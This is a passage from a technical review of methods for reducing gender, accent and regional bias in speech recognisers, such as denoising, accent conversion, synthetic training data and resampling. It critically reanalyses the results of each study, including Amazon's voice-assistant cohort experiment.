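### Removing noise before recognition

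Noise and poor connections affect some voices more than others. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the compression used in phone calls degrades women's speech more than men's. *DENOASR* (Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cleaning up recordings would narrow the gap in recognition accuracy between women and men.

They compared several noise removers and chose to combine DEMUCS, a neural network that separates speech from other sounds, with a filter that removes frequencies below 300 hertz (vibrations per second), where much background noise lies. The choice mattered because another neural network, MetricGAN+, widened the gap from 2.68 to 3.88 points with NVIDIA's NeMo recogniser.

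Cleaning helped unclear recordings but damaged clear ones, so Rai and colleagues cleaned only those with a low score for intelligibility. The standard score compares a noisy recording with a clean version of it. Since no clean version exists in ordinary use, they calculated a substitute from the recording alone:

score = log(E_signal / E_noise).

For each frequency, the software averages the strength of the sound over the recording. E_signal is the sum of the squares of these averages, and E_noise is the remaining energy, so the score is high when the sound at each frequency stays steady. This is an odd definition of intelligibility because speech changes constantly. A recording with a loud, steady hum could score higher than clear speech.

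To set the threshold, Rai and colleagues used transcripts for 10% of the recordings in each dataset. They tried a range of values and kept the one that narrowed the gap most while preserving accuracy. They defined the gap as

gap = |median WER of women's recordings − median WER of men's recordings|.

A median can hide many errors. Suppose 60% of each group's recordings have no errors, while the rest have a WER of 50% for women and 10% for men. Both medians are zero, so the gap between them is zero.

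The recordings came from lectures by Indian academics (TIE), European Parliament speeches (VoxPopuli), TED talks (TEDLIUM) and a multilingual collection from Google (FLEURS). Only 5.8% of the TIE data came from women, compared with 32% to 43% in the other three.

| Recogniser and dataset | WER before | WER after | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, TIE | 11.63% | 12.06% | 1.59 | 1.41 |
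| Whisper, VoxPopuli | 6.52% | 7.14% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Whisper, TEDLIUM | 2.86% | 3.12% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Whisper, FLEURS | 10.52% | 10.71% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| NeMo, TIE | 18.60% | 18.64% | 2.68 | 2.08 |
| NeMo, VoxPopuli | 2.71% | 3.33% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| NeMo, TEDLIUM | 5.26% | 5.26% | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| NeMo, FLEURS | 5.48% | 5.55% | 1.12 | 0.88 |

The gap narrowed in all eight tests, but overall WER rose in seven of them, so women, men or both had more errors in those seven. Rai and colleagues give no separate rates for women and men, so the gap may have narrowed through levelling down, with more errors for the group that previously had fewer. On the parliamentary speeches, closing gaps of 0.22 and 0.08 points raised overall WER by 0.62 points with each recogniser. The best result was NeMo's on TED talks, where most of a 1.13-point gap disappeared and overall WER stayed the same.

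Noise may be only part of the explanation even there. The pitch of nearly all adult voices is below 300 hertz, so the filter weakens one of the main differences between women's and men's voices along with the noise. Testing the filter on noise-free recordings would show how much this contributes.

The method barely changed regional differences. Among the Indian lecturers, the gap between speakers from different regions went from 2.14 to 2.09 points with Whisper and from 1.17 to 1.20 with NeMo. Removing noise cannot bring a speaker's vowels closer to those in the training data. Lin and colleagues also warn that it may add distortions that affect underrepresented speakers most.

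### Changing the tempo or the accent before recognition

Dysarthria, a condition that weakens or disrupts control of the speech muscles, often slows speech. Lin and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Prananta and colleagues adjusted the tempo of dysarthric speech to match that of healthy speakers. This narrowed the gap between the two groups in the rate of misrecognised speech sounds. Tempo is a promising target because software can change it without altering the vowels and consonants.

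An accent is harder to change, since the software must replace the sounds themselves and keep the words. Bai, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Accent Normalization Using Self-Supervised Discrete Tokens with Non-Parallel Data*, built a system called TokAN that does this in four steps:

1. HuBERT, the speech model used in several experiments on internal representations, turns the recording into a sequence of codes from a list of 1,000. Each code stands for a type of sound.
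2. The software merges repeated codes, which removes information about how long each sound lasted.
3. A second network translates the accented sequence into the sequence a native speaker would produce.
4. A synthesiser chooses native durations and generates new speech in the original speaker's voice.

Bai and colleagues tested TokAN on six non-native accents from L2-ARCTIC and on US speakers who had read the same sentences. Listeners rated the non-native speech as much less accented after conversion, with the average score falling from 46 to 26 on a 100-point scale. But the recogniser's WER rose slightly, from 15.86% on the original recordings to 16.25% on the converted ones, even though its training on LibriSpeech should have made it especially good at native speech.

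A control experiment suggests why. When Bai and colleagues turned the recordings into codes and back into speech without changing the accent, WER rose to 18.75%. So changing the accent recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost in rebuilding the speech.

The effect also varied widely by accent. For Vietnamese speakers, WER fell from 31.40% to 18.73%. If each accent counts equally in the overall average, the average WER for the other six, including US English, must have risen from about 13.3% to 15.8%. Conversion may therefore help speakers whom a recogniser transcribes very poorly and harm everyone else. Bai and colleagues conclude that the high WER limits the system's practical use.

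Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AccentCanvas*, built a system that can convert speech towards a US accent or a chosen non-native accent. It starts with a blank sequence of codes and first fills in those predicted with the highest confidence, guided by the original speech, the requested accent and the timing of the speaker's pauses. To test the conversion, they compared each output with recordings of the same sentence in different accents and counted how often the requested accent was the closest match. They measured WER with Whisper large-v3.

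The table compares their system with TokAN and three others. One of these, RWA, also receives the written text.

| System | WER, towards US accent | Closest match, US accent | WER, towards non-native accents | Closest match, non-native accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AccentCanvas | 16.9% | 84.4% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| TokAN | 19.9% | 77.4% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| CosyAccent | 10.9% | 67.8% | – | – |
| Vevo-Style | 29.2% | 54.8% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
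| RWA (with text) | 3.2% | 53.0% | 3.4% | 6.7% |

When systems converted speech towards non-native accents, the one that matched the accent most often also had by far the highest WER. Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained their own system on different data. Between the version with the weakest accents and the one with the strongest, the match rate rose from 1.7% to 21.7%, and WER rose from 8.5% to 26.4%. We would expect some of this increase in WER with any convincing accent, because recognisers also make more errors on real non-native speech.

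The trade-off between accent match and WER is less clear for conversion towards a US accent, the direction that might help a recogniser. CosyAccent matched the accent less often than the new system and had a lower WER, but Vevo-Style matched it less often and had a higher WER. Among versions of the new system, the one with the best accent match in normal operation also had the lowest WER. Stronger conversion can therefore raise recognition error, but does not always do so.

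These results do not make conversion look attractive for a modern recogniser. Kim and colleagues report no WER for the unconverted recordings, but in Roll and colleagues' tests of example recordings, Phi-4-Multimodal had a WER of 6.5% on L2-ARCTIC when given no examples. The comparison is rough because the recognisers and sentences differ. Only RWA had a lower WER, and a recogniser cannot use it because it needs to know the words in advance.

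Speed, at least, is becoming less of an obstacle to accent conversion. *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system to convert an accent while the person is still speaking.

### Making speakers sound like the majority

Converting an accent or adjusting a speaker's tempo helps a recogniser by making unusual speech more like the speech that dominates its training data. Lin and colleagues object that this adapts the user instead of the model, treating a weakness of the recogniser as a fault in the speaker. It requires some people, but not those with the standard accent, to assimilate before the technology works for them.

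How serious this is depends partly on who hears the converted voice. Nobody does if a dictation program converts a recording, transcribes it and deletes it. But a call centre that plays the converted voice to customers changes how the speaker comes across to them, and an accent is often part of someone's identity. Even conversion that nobody hears could have a drawback, because a company that can alter the input has less reason to collect recordings of the accents its recogniser handles badly.

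The main reply is that a clinic buying speech recognition from a large company cannot retrain the model, and neither can its patients. Refusing to alter the audio would leave them with more errors until someone builds a better recogniser. Lin and colleagues accept conversion as a stopgap when the model cannot be changed.

This reply works only if conversion reduces errors. TokAN reduced them for Vietnamese speakers but apparently not for most others, so a clinic would need to test each accent separately. It should also let patients turn conversion off. Denoising largely avoids the objection because it aims to change the recording conditions without changing how a person speaks.

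Altered copies of training recordings avoid it too, since they usually make majority speech resemble minority speech and don't change users' own speech. But they raise a question about consent. Lin and colleagues note that people who contribute recordings to a public collection have not usually agreed to let others change the gender or accent of their voices.

### Adding women's voices to the training data

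*No Pitch Left Behind* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) used a training collection of TED talks in which men spoke about 70% of the segments. To correct the imbalance, the researchers altered some men's recordings to sound like women, and some women's to sound like men, each time the recordings came up in training.

For a female target voice, the software draws a new median pitch from a normal distribution with a mean of 250 hertz and a standard deviation of 17. For a male voice, the mean is 140 and the standard deviation 20. It then multiplies the recording's pitch by

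α = new median pitch / original median pitch.

For a man with a median pitch of 125 hertz and a target of 250, the software would multiply the pitch by 2 throughout, which preserves the shape of his intonation. It also multiplies the formants by 1.2 for a female voice or 0.8 for a male one, and restores the original duration.

Fucci and colleagues tried two policies for altering voices. Under the "opposite" policy, they changed the voice's gender in 70% of men's segments and 30% of women's. They describe the result as balanced, but because men spoke 70% of the segments, these rates would make about 70% of the voices female. Under the "random" policy, they altered half the segments and chose the target gender by chance, changing only the pitch if the target matched the speaker's gender. This made about 40% of the voices female. For comparison, they trained another model with vocal tract length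 perturbation, which changes the frequency axis without regard to gender. All the models also used random spectrogram masks.

They tested the models on a larger set of 27 talks and a smaller set of 12.

| Training method | Women, 27 talks | Men, 27 talks | Overall, 27 talks | Women, 12 talks | Men, 12 talks | Overall, 12 talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original voices | 8.51% | 10.79% | 10.10% | 8.72% | 6.59% | 7.53% |
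| Vocal tract length perturbation | 8.61% | 11.03% | 10.30% | 9.04% | 7.61% | 8.24% |
| Random | 7.67% | 10.50% | 9.65% | 8.10% | 6.62% | 7.28% |
| Opposite | 7.70% | 10.59% | 9.72% | 8.40% | 7.02% | 7.63% |

Among the altered versions, the random policy worked best for both women and men. It lowered women's WER by 0.84 points on one test and 0.62 on the other. Men's WER fell by 0.29 points on the larger test and rose by a negligible 0.03 on the smaller.

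On the smaller test, however, the opposite policy left a narrower gap, 1.38 points compared with 1.48, partly because it raised men's WER by 0.43 points. Women's WER was also higher than under the random policy. On the larger test, women already had the lower WER, so the random policy widened the gap from 2.28 to 2.83 points while improving recognition for both. Choosing by the gap alone would have meant rejecting the random policy on both tests, even though it was the better method.

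Accent can also distort a comparison of genders. Men did worse in the larger test, and Fucci and colleagues suggest this was because the men had a wider range of accents, from northern European to Kenyan, while most of the non-American women were native speakers from Canada or Australia.

Shifting pitch alone gave smaller gains for women, and shifting it only within a speaker's own gender removed the overall benefit. The largest improvements were for unusually high voices, including men at about 220 hertz and women between 270 and 280 hertz. This supports the explanation that the altered copies filled in parts of the vocal range that were rare in the original data. The evidence is limited because there were few speakers and Fucci and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

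### More voices with the same accent

A collection of non-native speech may contain too few people for a recogniser to separate the accent from the individual voices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating bias against non-native accents*, used voice conversion to add speakers. Their converter separates a speaker's voice from their words and pronunciation, then combines those words and that pronunciation with another person's voice. This produces speech in a new voice with the same accent.

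The researchers converted 14.1 hours of Dutch speech from 86 non-native speakers into the voices of English speakers from another collection, which produced 23.4 hours of new speech. They also made copies at 1.1 and 0.9 times the original speed. They trained the first recogniser only on 380 hours of standard Dutch. The others were also trained on 36 hours of real speech from the collection used for the main tests, including the 14.1 non-native hours and 22 hours from native-speaking children, teenagers and older adults.

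| Training data | Native, read | Non-native, read | Gap, read (points) | Native, dialogue | Non-native, dialogue | Gap, dialogue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Dutch only | 24.90% | 53.73% | 28.83 | 30.77% | 60.26% | 29.49 |
| + real speech | 5.37% | 21.16% | 15.79 | 20.12% | 36.50% | 16.38 |
| + real speech and speed copies | 4.98% | 18.75% | 13.77 | 20.22% | 33.16% | 12.94 |
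| + real speech and converted voices | 4.88% | 18.83% | 13.95 | 20.80% | 34.32% | 13.52 |
| + real speech and both | 4.79% | 18.38% | 13.59 | 19.62% | 32.24% | 12.62 |

The dialogue columns refer to people talking to a machine. Real recordings accounted for 86% of the total reduction in the gap for read speech and 78% for dialogue. Part of that benefit was unrelated to accent, because native speakers' WER on read speech also fell by nearly 20 points. The recogniser must have benefited from training on the same age groups, recording conditions or kinds of text as in the test.

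The altered copies added a smaller but useful improvement and did not make recognition worse for native speakers. WER on standard broadcast news was 9.64% after training on standard Dutch alone and 9.27% after training on everything. But converting voices was no better than changing the speed, which takes one command in a common audio program. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the smaller collection, average WER was 56.7% without copies, 46.4% with converted voices and 35.9% with speed copies. Using both gave 31.6%, so conversion contributed something that speed changes did not.

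How the recogniser learns from the altered copies also affects overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the standard Dutch model on all the real and altered speech from the smaller collection, instead of training on everything together. This produced the narrowest dialogue gap, 10.13 points, but WER was higher for both groups than with joint training, at 23.90% for native and 34.03% for non-native speakers. On broadcast news, WER rose to 43.76%.

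*Exploring data augmentation in bias mitigation against non-native-accented speech* (2023) extended the comparison to Flemish and added pitch changes and random spectrogram masks. Lin and colleagues report that, in both Dutch and Flemish, voice conversion combined with speed changes or masks reduced the bias more than conversion alone.

Another Dutch study, *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias* (2023), found that speed changes helped native speakers, while adding masks particularly helped non-native ones. Vocal tract length normalisation gave similar accuracy with far less training data. The bias against non-native speakers was still the largest the researchers measured. They concluded that such simple changes cannot easily make up for the differences between native and non-native speech. This makes sense for normalisation in particular, because it rescales all frequencies together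 and so cannot move one vowel relative to another.

### Pairs that should produce the same transcript

Training on altered copies teaches a recogniser to transcribe each version correctly, but it does not directly require the same output for the original and the copy. *Counterfactually Fair Automatic Speech Recognition* (Sari, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo, 2021) makes matching output an explicit goal. It defines a recogniser as fair if changing a person's gender, age, education or race, while keeping everything that does not depend on that attribute the same, leaves the probabilities of the possible transcripts unchanged.

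Lin and colleagues describe how the method puts this into practice. Voice conversion changes the apparent gender, age or education of a speaker, and a penalty discourages the recogniser from treating the original and the converted version differently. In general form, such training minimises

L_words(x) + λ × D(P(transcript | x), P(transcript | x′)),

where x is the original recording, x′ is the converted one, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The weight λ determines how much consistency counts compared with accuracy.

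A recogniser could satisfy the penalty by transcribing both versions equally badly. The first term counteracts this, but if λ is too large, training could still reduce accuracy for the better-served group.

The method also depends on a converter that changes only the intended trait. That is plausible for pitch and formants, which are physically connected to sex and age. Education has no such connection to the voice, so a converter that learns the average difference between speakers with more and less education will probably also learn differences in regional accent, age and recording conditions.

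### Synthetic accents

Accent conversion, unlike voice conversion, can produce accented speech from recordings of people who do not have the accent. Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, converted US audiobook recordings into seven accents, producing 53 hours of synthetic speech for each. They trained two recognisers on a mixture of 80% real US speech and 20% synthetic speech. One was trained from scratch, and the other started from a version of HuBERT already trained on US recordings.

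| Recogniser and training data | US, clean | US, harder | Arabic | Hindi | Mandarin | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, US only | 4.1% | 10.2% | 24.7% | 23.5% | 33.9% | 37.9% |
| From scratch, + 7 accents | 3.8% | 9.7% | 23.4% | 22.4% | 32.2% | 37.6% |
| HuBERT, US only | 9.8% | 16.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 34.2% | 43.4% |
| HuBERT, + 7 accents | 9.8% | 16.1% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 43.1% |

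The recogniser trained from scratch improved for the three synthesised accents in the test and for US speakers. On clean recordings, the difference in WER between Mandarin and US speakers narrowed from 29.8 to 28.4 points, but the ratio of their WERs rose from 8.3 to 8.5 because WER fell by a larger proportion for US speakers. WER barely changed for European accents, which Klumpp and colleagues had not synthesised, and it rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points when they added only one synthetic accent at a time.

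The HuBERT recogniser's WER rose by 1.1 to 3.1 points on the accents that the synthetic speech was supposed to cover. Klumpp and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model's earlier training included neither accented nor synthetic speech.

Even these modest gains may be slightly overstated. The converter had learned its Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin accents from the few speakers in L2-ARCTIC, and Klumpp and colleagues tested the recognisers on the same collection. When they tried to extract a description of accent from these recordings, the results often grouped by individual speaker rather than by accent. The synthetic speech might therefore contain some personal habits of the test speakers.

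Speech synthesis has improved a great deal since then. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic speaker of Indian or Korean English from only ten recordings, about 36 seconds of speech. They adapted a synthesiser to the recorded voice, then used a large language model to rewrite the US pronunciation of each sentence. For Indian English, for example, the model might replace the "w" in "will" with a "v".

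They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on 500 synthetic recordings and tested it on real speech. Only the first speaker listed for each accent had supplied recordings for the synthesiser. The table gives the average WER over seven runs and the result of fine-tuning on real recordings.

| Speaker | Before | Adapted voice only | Adapted voice and rewritten accent | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian TNI | 25.4% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
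| Indian RRBI | 25.3% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| Indian SVBI | 26.1% | 17.4% | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| Korean HKK | 28.1% | 22.2% | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| Korean YDCK | 20.5% | 15.3% | 13.2% | 11.6% |
| Korean YKWK | 21.5% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 12.3% |

WER fell for all six speakers, including the four whose voices the synthesiser had never copied, but most of the benefit came without rewriting the accent. To test whether the rewriting mattered, Halychanskyi and colleagues replaced the same proportion of speech sounds with random ones (19% for Indian English and 35% for Korean). The experiment on masking accent cues lacked this kind of control.

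Random replacement worked nearly as well for Indian English and only modestly less well for Korean. Even the true accented pronunciations, taken from careful annotations of Indian speakers, usually beat random ones by less than one point. Adding the true rhythm and melody raised the advantage to about two points. The recogniser seems to have learned mainly to handle unexpected sounds.

The random copies were useful despite being hard to understand. Whisper had a WER of 93.4% on the random Korean ones. Rewriting did not make the Korean copies sound more Korean, according to an automatic measure of accent, although recognition improved. *Partial Accent-Control Editing in Frozen Speech Representations for Accent Conversion* (2026) also suggests that a Korean accent is difficult to synthesise. Its strongest setting produced the intended accent in 97.2% of Vietnamese outputs and 91.7% of Spanish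 ones, but in only 9.2% of Korean ones. Developers who want to train on synthetic accents therefore need to check the results for each accent separately.

Real recordings remained far more useful than synthetic ones. Adding 500 synthetic recordings to three real ones lowered WER for Indian English from 19.5% to 16.8% and made the result depend much less on which three the researchers had picked. With about eight real recordings, however, leaving out the synthetic ones gave better results. For Korean English, this took about 25 real recordings. Halychanskyi and colleagues think the synthetic speech diluted what the recogniser could learn from the real recordings, which made up only a small fraction of the training mix because the number of synthetic ones was fixed at 500.

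## Who gains and who loses when training data are resampled?

Engineers can also leave the recordings unchanged and resample the training data so that some groups' recordings appear more or less often. In a test on commercial voice-assistant speech, Amazon made its recogniser more accurate for a small, badly served group of customers and slightly less accurate for nearly everyone else. Academic experiments with training sets of a fixed size have produced less consistent results. A larger share of the training set helped some groups and made no clear difference to others. In one experiment, the number of different speakers mattered more than the demographic mix.

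### How the mix of recordings steers training

Training adjusts a recogniser's parameters, θ, to lower the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives the correct transcript a higher probability. Let L_A(θ) be the average loss on recordings of group A and L_B(θ) the average loss on recordings of group B. If the two groups make up shares f_A and f_B of the training set, the loss over the whole set is

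L(θ) = f_A × L_A(θ) + f_B × L_B(θ).

Training minimises the average loss over all recordings, so each group's loss is weighted by its share of the recordings. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the recordings and group B supplies the rest, and a change to the model's parameters would lower A's average loss by 0.02 but raise B's by 0.10. The overall average would change by 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.10 = −0.008, so training favours the change. If engineers resample the data so that each group supplies half the recordings, the same change would raise the overall average by 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.04, so training moves away from it.

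Reweighting produces the same total loss without resampling the recordings. To give group g a target share a_g, the software multiplies the loss on each of the group's recordings by a_g/f_g, where f_g is the group's share of the original data. Here the weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B, so the weighted loss is again half L_A and half L_B. These weights stay fixed throughout training, although other methods adjust them during training.

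The two techniques are equal only on average, because each training step uses a few recordings drawn at random. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that the expected step is the same but its variability is not. With reweighting, a recording from group B turns up in only one draw out of ten and then counts five times. If every recording pulls equally hard on a single parameter, the average squared pull is

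0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 ≈ 2.8,

compared with 1 for resampling. In a toy problem with one good solution and one worse one, An and colleagues started both techniques beside the good solution. Resampled training stayed there, while reweighted training jumped to the worse solution.

Very large networks weaken the equivalence further. A network that can fit every training example drives both groups' losses towards zero, so the weights multiplying them hardly matter. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making image classifiers larger raised the worst-served group's error under reweighting but lowered it when the researchers dropped majority examples instead. On celebrity photographs, a large network trained on the reduced set had an error rate of 15.1% for the worst-served group, compared with 25.6% for a smaller network trained with reweighting.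 The two networks had almost the same average error.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) got good results with reweighting on the same photographs, but training of its best model stopped after three passes. By then, training had used only about 44% of the majority examples, in effect dropping the rest.

### What dropping and repeating recordings cost

The results of those image experiments support dropping majority examples, but the experiments were designed around misleading cues that are common in the majority group. A recogniser also uses recordings of standard speech to learn vocabulary, grammar and most of the sounds that all speakers share. Lin and colleagues warn that dropping these recordings discards useful information and can reduce overall accuracy.

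A formula from Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, shows how this waste arises. It approximates the error for group g as

error_g ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ,

where n_g is the amount of data from the group and n is the total from all groups. The constants σ² and τ² measure how much each kind of data matters, p and q how quickly the benefit fades, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is.

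For example, suppose that the amounts are in hours, p and q are both ½, σ² is 50, τ² is 100 and δ is 3 for both groups.

| Training set | WER, standard accent | WER, minority accent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 hours standard, 100 minority | 7.8% | 11.2% | 3.3 points |
| 800 hours standard, 200 minority | 7.9% | 9.7% | 1.8 points |
| 100 hours standard, 100 minority | 15.1% | 15.1% | 0 points |

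Removing 800 hours of standard speech from the training data closes the gap completely but makes recognition worse for both groups, an extreme case of levelling down. Replacing 100 hours of standard speech with new minority speech makes recognition 0.1 points worse for standard speakers and 1.5 points better for minority speakers, because an extra hour of training data helps more when a group has few hours.

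Overall accuracy can improve too. If minority speakers produce 10% of the words, the overall WER in this example falls from 8.16% to 8.11%. When data are equally valuable for every group, a group's best share of the recordings under the formula is proportional to its share of users raised to the power 1/(1 + p). A group making up 10% of users should then supply about 19% of the recordings. Rolf and colleagues therefore conclude that even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should often over-represent minorities.

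That advice concerns new recordings. Repeating old ones increases the group's weight but adds no new voices or sentences. To make up half of the training mix, the 100 hours of minority speech in the first row would have to appear nine times for each time the standard speech appears. After ten passes through this mix, the recogniser would have processed each minority recording 90 times and might have begun to memorise it. Lin and colleagues identify this overfitting as the main risk of repetition. Random masks or speed changes reduce the risk by making the copies differ.

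The formula also assumes that more data from one group never harms another, whereas the weighted loss shows how the groups can compete. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

### Amazon's test on voice-assistant speech

Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, describe what they believe was the first attempt to reduce demographic gaps in a commercial-scale recogniser. The model was small by current standards, with 39 million parameters, but Amazon had trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of requests to its voice assistant.

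The researchers did not know their customers' demographics, so they tried two ways of finding a badly served group, which they called the bottom cohort. They called everyone else the top cohort.

- **ZIP codes:** Using US census data, they looked for postal areas in which at least 75% of residents belonged to one demographic category. They chose the category with the largest drop in the recogniser's confidence, without naming it. It covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes and 0.8% of the data.
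- **Voice clusters:** A network turned the sound of each customer saying the assistant's wake word into an embedding. The software grouped similar voices into 50 clusters, ranked these by the recogniser's confidence, and put the lowest 10% in the bottom cohort.

With an older recogniser, the bottom cohort's WER was 41.7% higher than the top cohort's when speakers were grouped by ZIP code and 65.0% higher when they were grouped by voice. Dheram and colleagues conclude that voice clusters are better at finding disparities. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two groupings used different test sets and a method that picks clusters by low confidence will tend to find high error rates. The researchers also did not examine what the people in the bottom clusters had in common, which could include noisy homes as well as accents.

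Human transcribers also had more trouble with customers from the bottom ZIP codes. Three people transcribed each recording independently, and all three disagreed on 26.2% of these customers' recordings, compared with 16.9% of the others. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the reference transcripts.

The team tried to narrow the gap only for the ZIP-code cohorts. They used two methods, separately and together:

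- **Added recordings:** They selected more recordings from the bottom ZIP codes until these made up 9.0% of the training data. A stronger recogniser wrote the transcripts, which saved the cost of human transcription but could pass on its own mistakes.
- **Cohort label:** They attached two numbers to the speech features to show whether a recording came from a top or bottom ZIP code, and left the training mix unchanged.

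The test set had 31 hours of speech from the top cohort and only 2 from the bottom. The paper reports relative changes but no absolute WERs, so the table sets the top cohort's original WER to 1. The last column gives the share of all words that the bottom cohort would have to speak for the total number of errors to stay the same.

| Method | Top WER | Bottom WER | Relative gap | Break-even share |
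|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 1.563 | 56.3% | – |
| Added recordings | 1.016 | 1.485 | 46.2% | 17% |
| Cohort label | 1.016 | 1.407 | 38.5% | 9% |
| Both | 1.016 | 1.422 | 40.0% | 10% |

The label lowered the bottom cohort's WER by 10%, compared with 5% for the added recordings. The recordings' benefit is strikingly small given that they increased the cohort's speech about twelvefold, assuming the rest of the training data stayed the same.

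Dheram and colleagues expected the two methods to work better together. To find out why this did not happen, they trained a classifier to identify a speaker's cohort from sound alone and ran it on the added recordings. It assigned only 40% of them to the bottom cohort, so most of the recordings may not have had the features that caused the errors. The cohort label, which was the same for everyone in a ZIP code, may often have been misleading.

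### Counting the errors

*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* claims in its abstract that both methods narrowed the gap "without deteriorating overall recognition accuracy". But the top cohort's word error rate rose by a relative 1.6% with each method, and that cohort includes nearly all speakers.

With the added recordings, the bottom cohort's WER fell by 1.563 − 1.485 = 0.078, while the top cohort's rose by 0.016. If the bottom cohort produces a share s of all words, the overall WER changes by

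0.016 × (1 − s) − 0.078 × s.

If the cohort's 0.8% share of the data is also its share of the words, overall WER rises by about 0.015 from its original 1.0045, an increase of 1.5%. The label gives almost the same result. In total, customers in the top cohort would have about 25 new errors for every error that the added recordings removed for the bottom cohort, or 13 with the label.

Setting the formula to zero gives the break-even share:

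s = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.078) ≈ 17%.

With the label, the bottom cohort's word error rate (WER) falls by 0.156, and the cohort would have to supply about 9% of the speech for overall errors to break even. Its real share was far below the break-even shares for both the label and the added recordings. Even in the test set, where the cohort supplied 2 of the 33 hours, overall errors would have risen by about 1% with the added recordings and 0.5% with the label.

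The size of the top cohort's WER increase is uncertain because the published percentages may come from rounded WERs. All of them fit a top-cohort WER that rises from 64 to 65 units and a bottom-cohort WER that falls from 100 to 95, 90 or 91. If Dheram and colleagues calculated them from rounded WERs, such as 6.4% and 6.5%, the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3%. The break-even shares and the difference between the label alone and both methods together would be just as uncertain. The study also reports no repeated training runs.

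On those illustrative WERs, a customer in the top cohort would see one more error in every 1,000 words, and one in the bottom cohort would see 5 or 10 fewer. Many people would accept that trade-off, particularly if the bottom cohort's error rate made the assistant hard to use. The paper should still have reported the top cohort's loss as a cost to overall accuracy. The cohort label depends on the customer's ZIP code, so a company that has the code when the recogniser is in use might avoid this loss by keeping the original model for the top cohort and using the new one only for the bottom.

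### Changing the share of women

Gender is easier to study than accent because many speech collections record it. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of French radio and television, in which women had 23% of the speaking time. Its word error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

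The shortage of women's speech doesn't explain all the results. Among presenters and others who spoke often, the median WER was 21% for both women and men, although women had an even smaller share of the speaking time in that part of the training data. The gap between women and men was significant only among occasional speakers. Garnerin and colleagues suggest that it disappears when there is enough speech from each person, and practised speakers may also be easier to recognise.

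ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, directly tested how the share of women in the training data affects WER. They fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on 11 sets of LibriSpeech recordings, raising the share read by women from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Every set contained 2,671 audiobook chapters, so each added chapter read by a woman replaced one read by a man. They tested all the models on the harder LibriSpeech test set, which has 17 women and 16 men. A positive gap in the table means men had the higher WER.

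| Women in training set | WER, women | WER, men | Overall WER | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | 10.26% | −2.62 |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 8.45% | −0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | 8.88% | 1.47 |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | 8.24% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | 9.59% | 0.79 |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | 8.72% | −0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | 8.72% | 0.44 |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | 9.12% | 0.09 |
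| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | 7.58% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | 9.91% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | 9.95% | 1.26 |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | 8.56% | 1.89 |

Training on data with no women gave the smallest gap between women's and men's word error rates (WER), 0.06 points, but neither group had its lowest WER with that mix. Both did best with 70% women, which also gave the lowest overall WER. Men did worst with 90% women.

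The 70% mix is clearly better than the 60% mix, which ElGhazaly and colleagues describe as the best balance between accuracy and fairness because its gap was only 0.09 points. At 70%, the gap is 0.10 points wider, but WER is about 1.5 points lower for both women and men.

They also conclude that adding women's speech generally improved recognition for women and harmed it for men, but the table gives little support for this. Across the 11 mixes, the correlation between the percentage of women in training and women's WER is only 0.07, whereas their conclusion predicts a negative correlation. For men the correlation is 0.36, in the expected direction, but with 11 results it would have to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant.

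Women's and men's error rates tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.59. When the share of women in the training data rose from 70% to 80%, the overall WER rose by 2.3 points, more than the gap between women and men in any of the fine-tuned models. A shift of ten percentage points in the mix is unlikely to harm both groups so much. ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest that the range of pitches in each training set may explain the pattern, citing the set with 10% women, which had few high voices. But the set with no women had even fewer, and its overall WER was lower.

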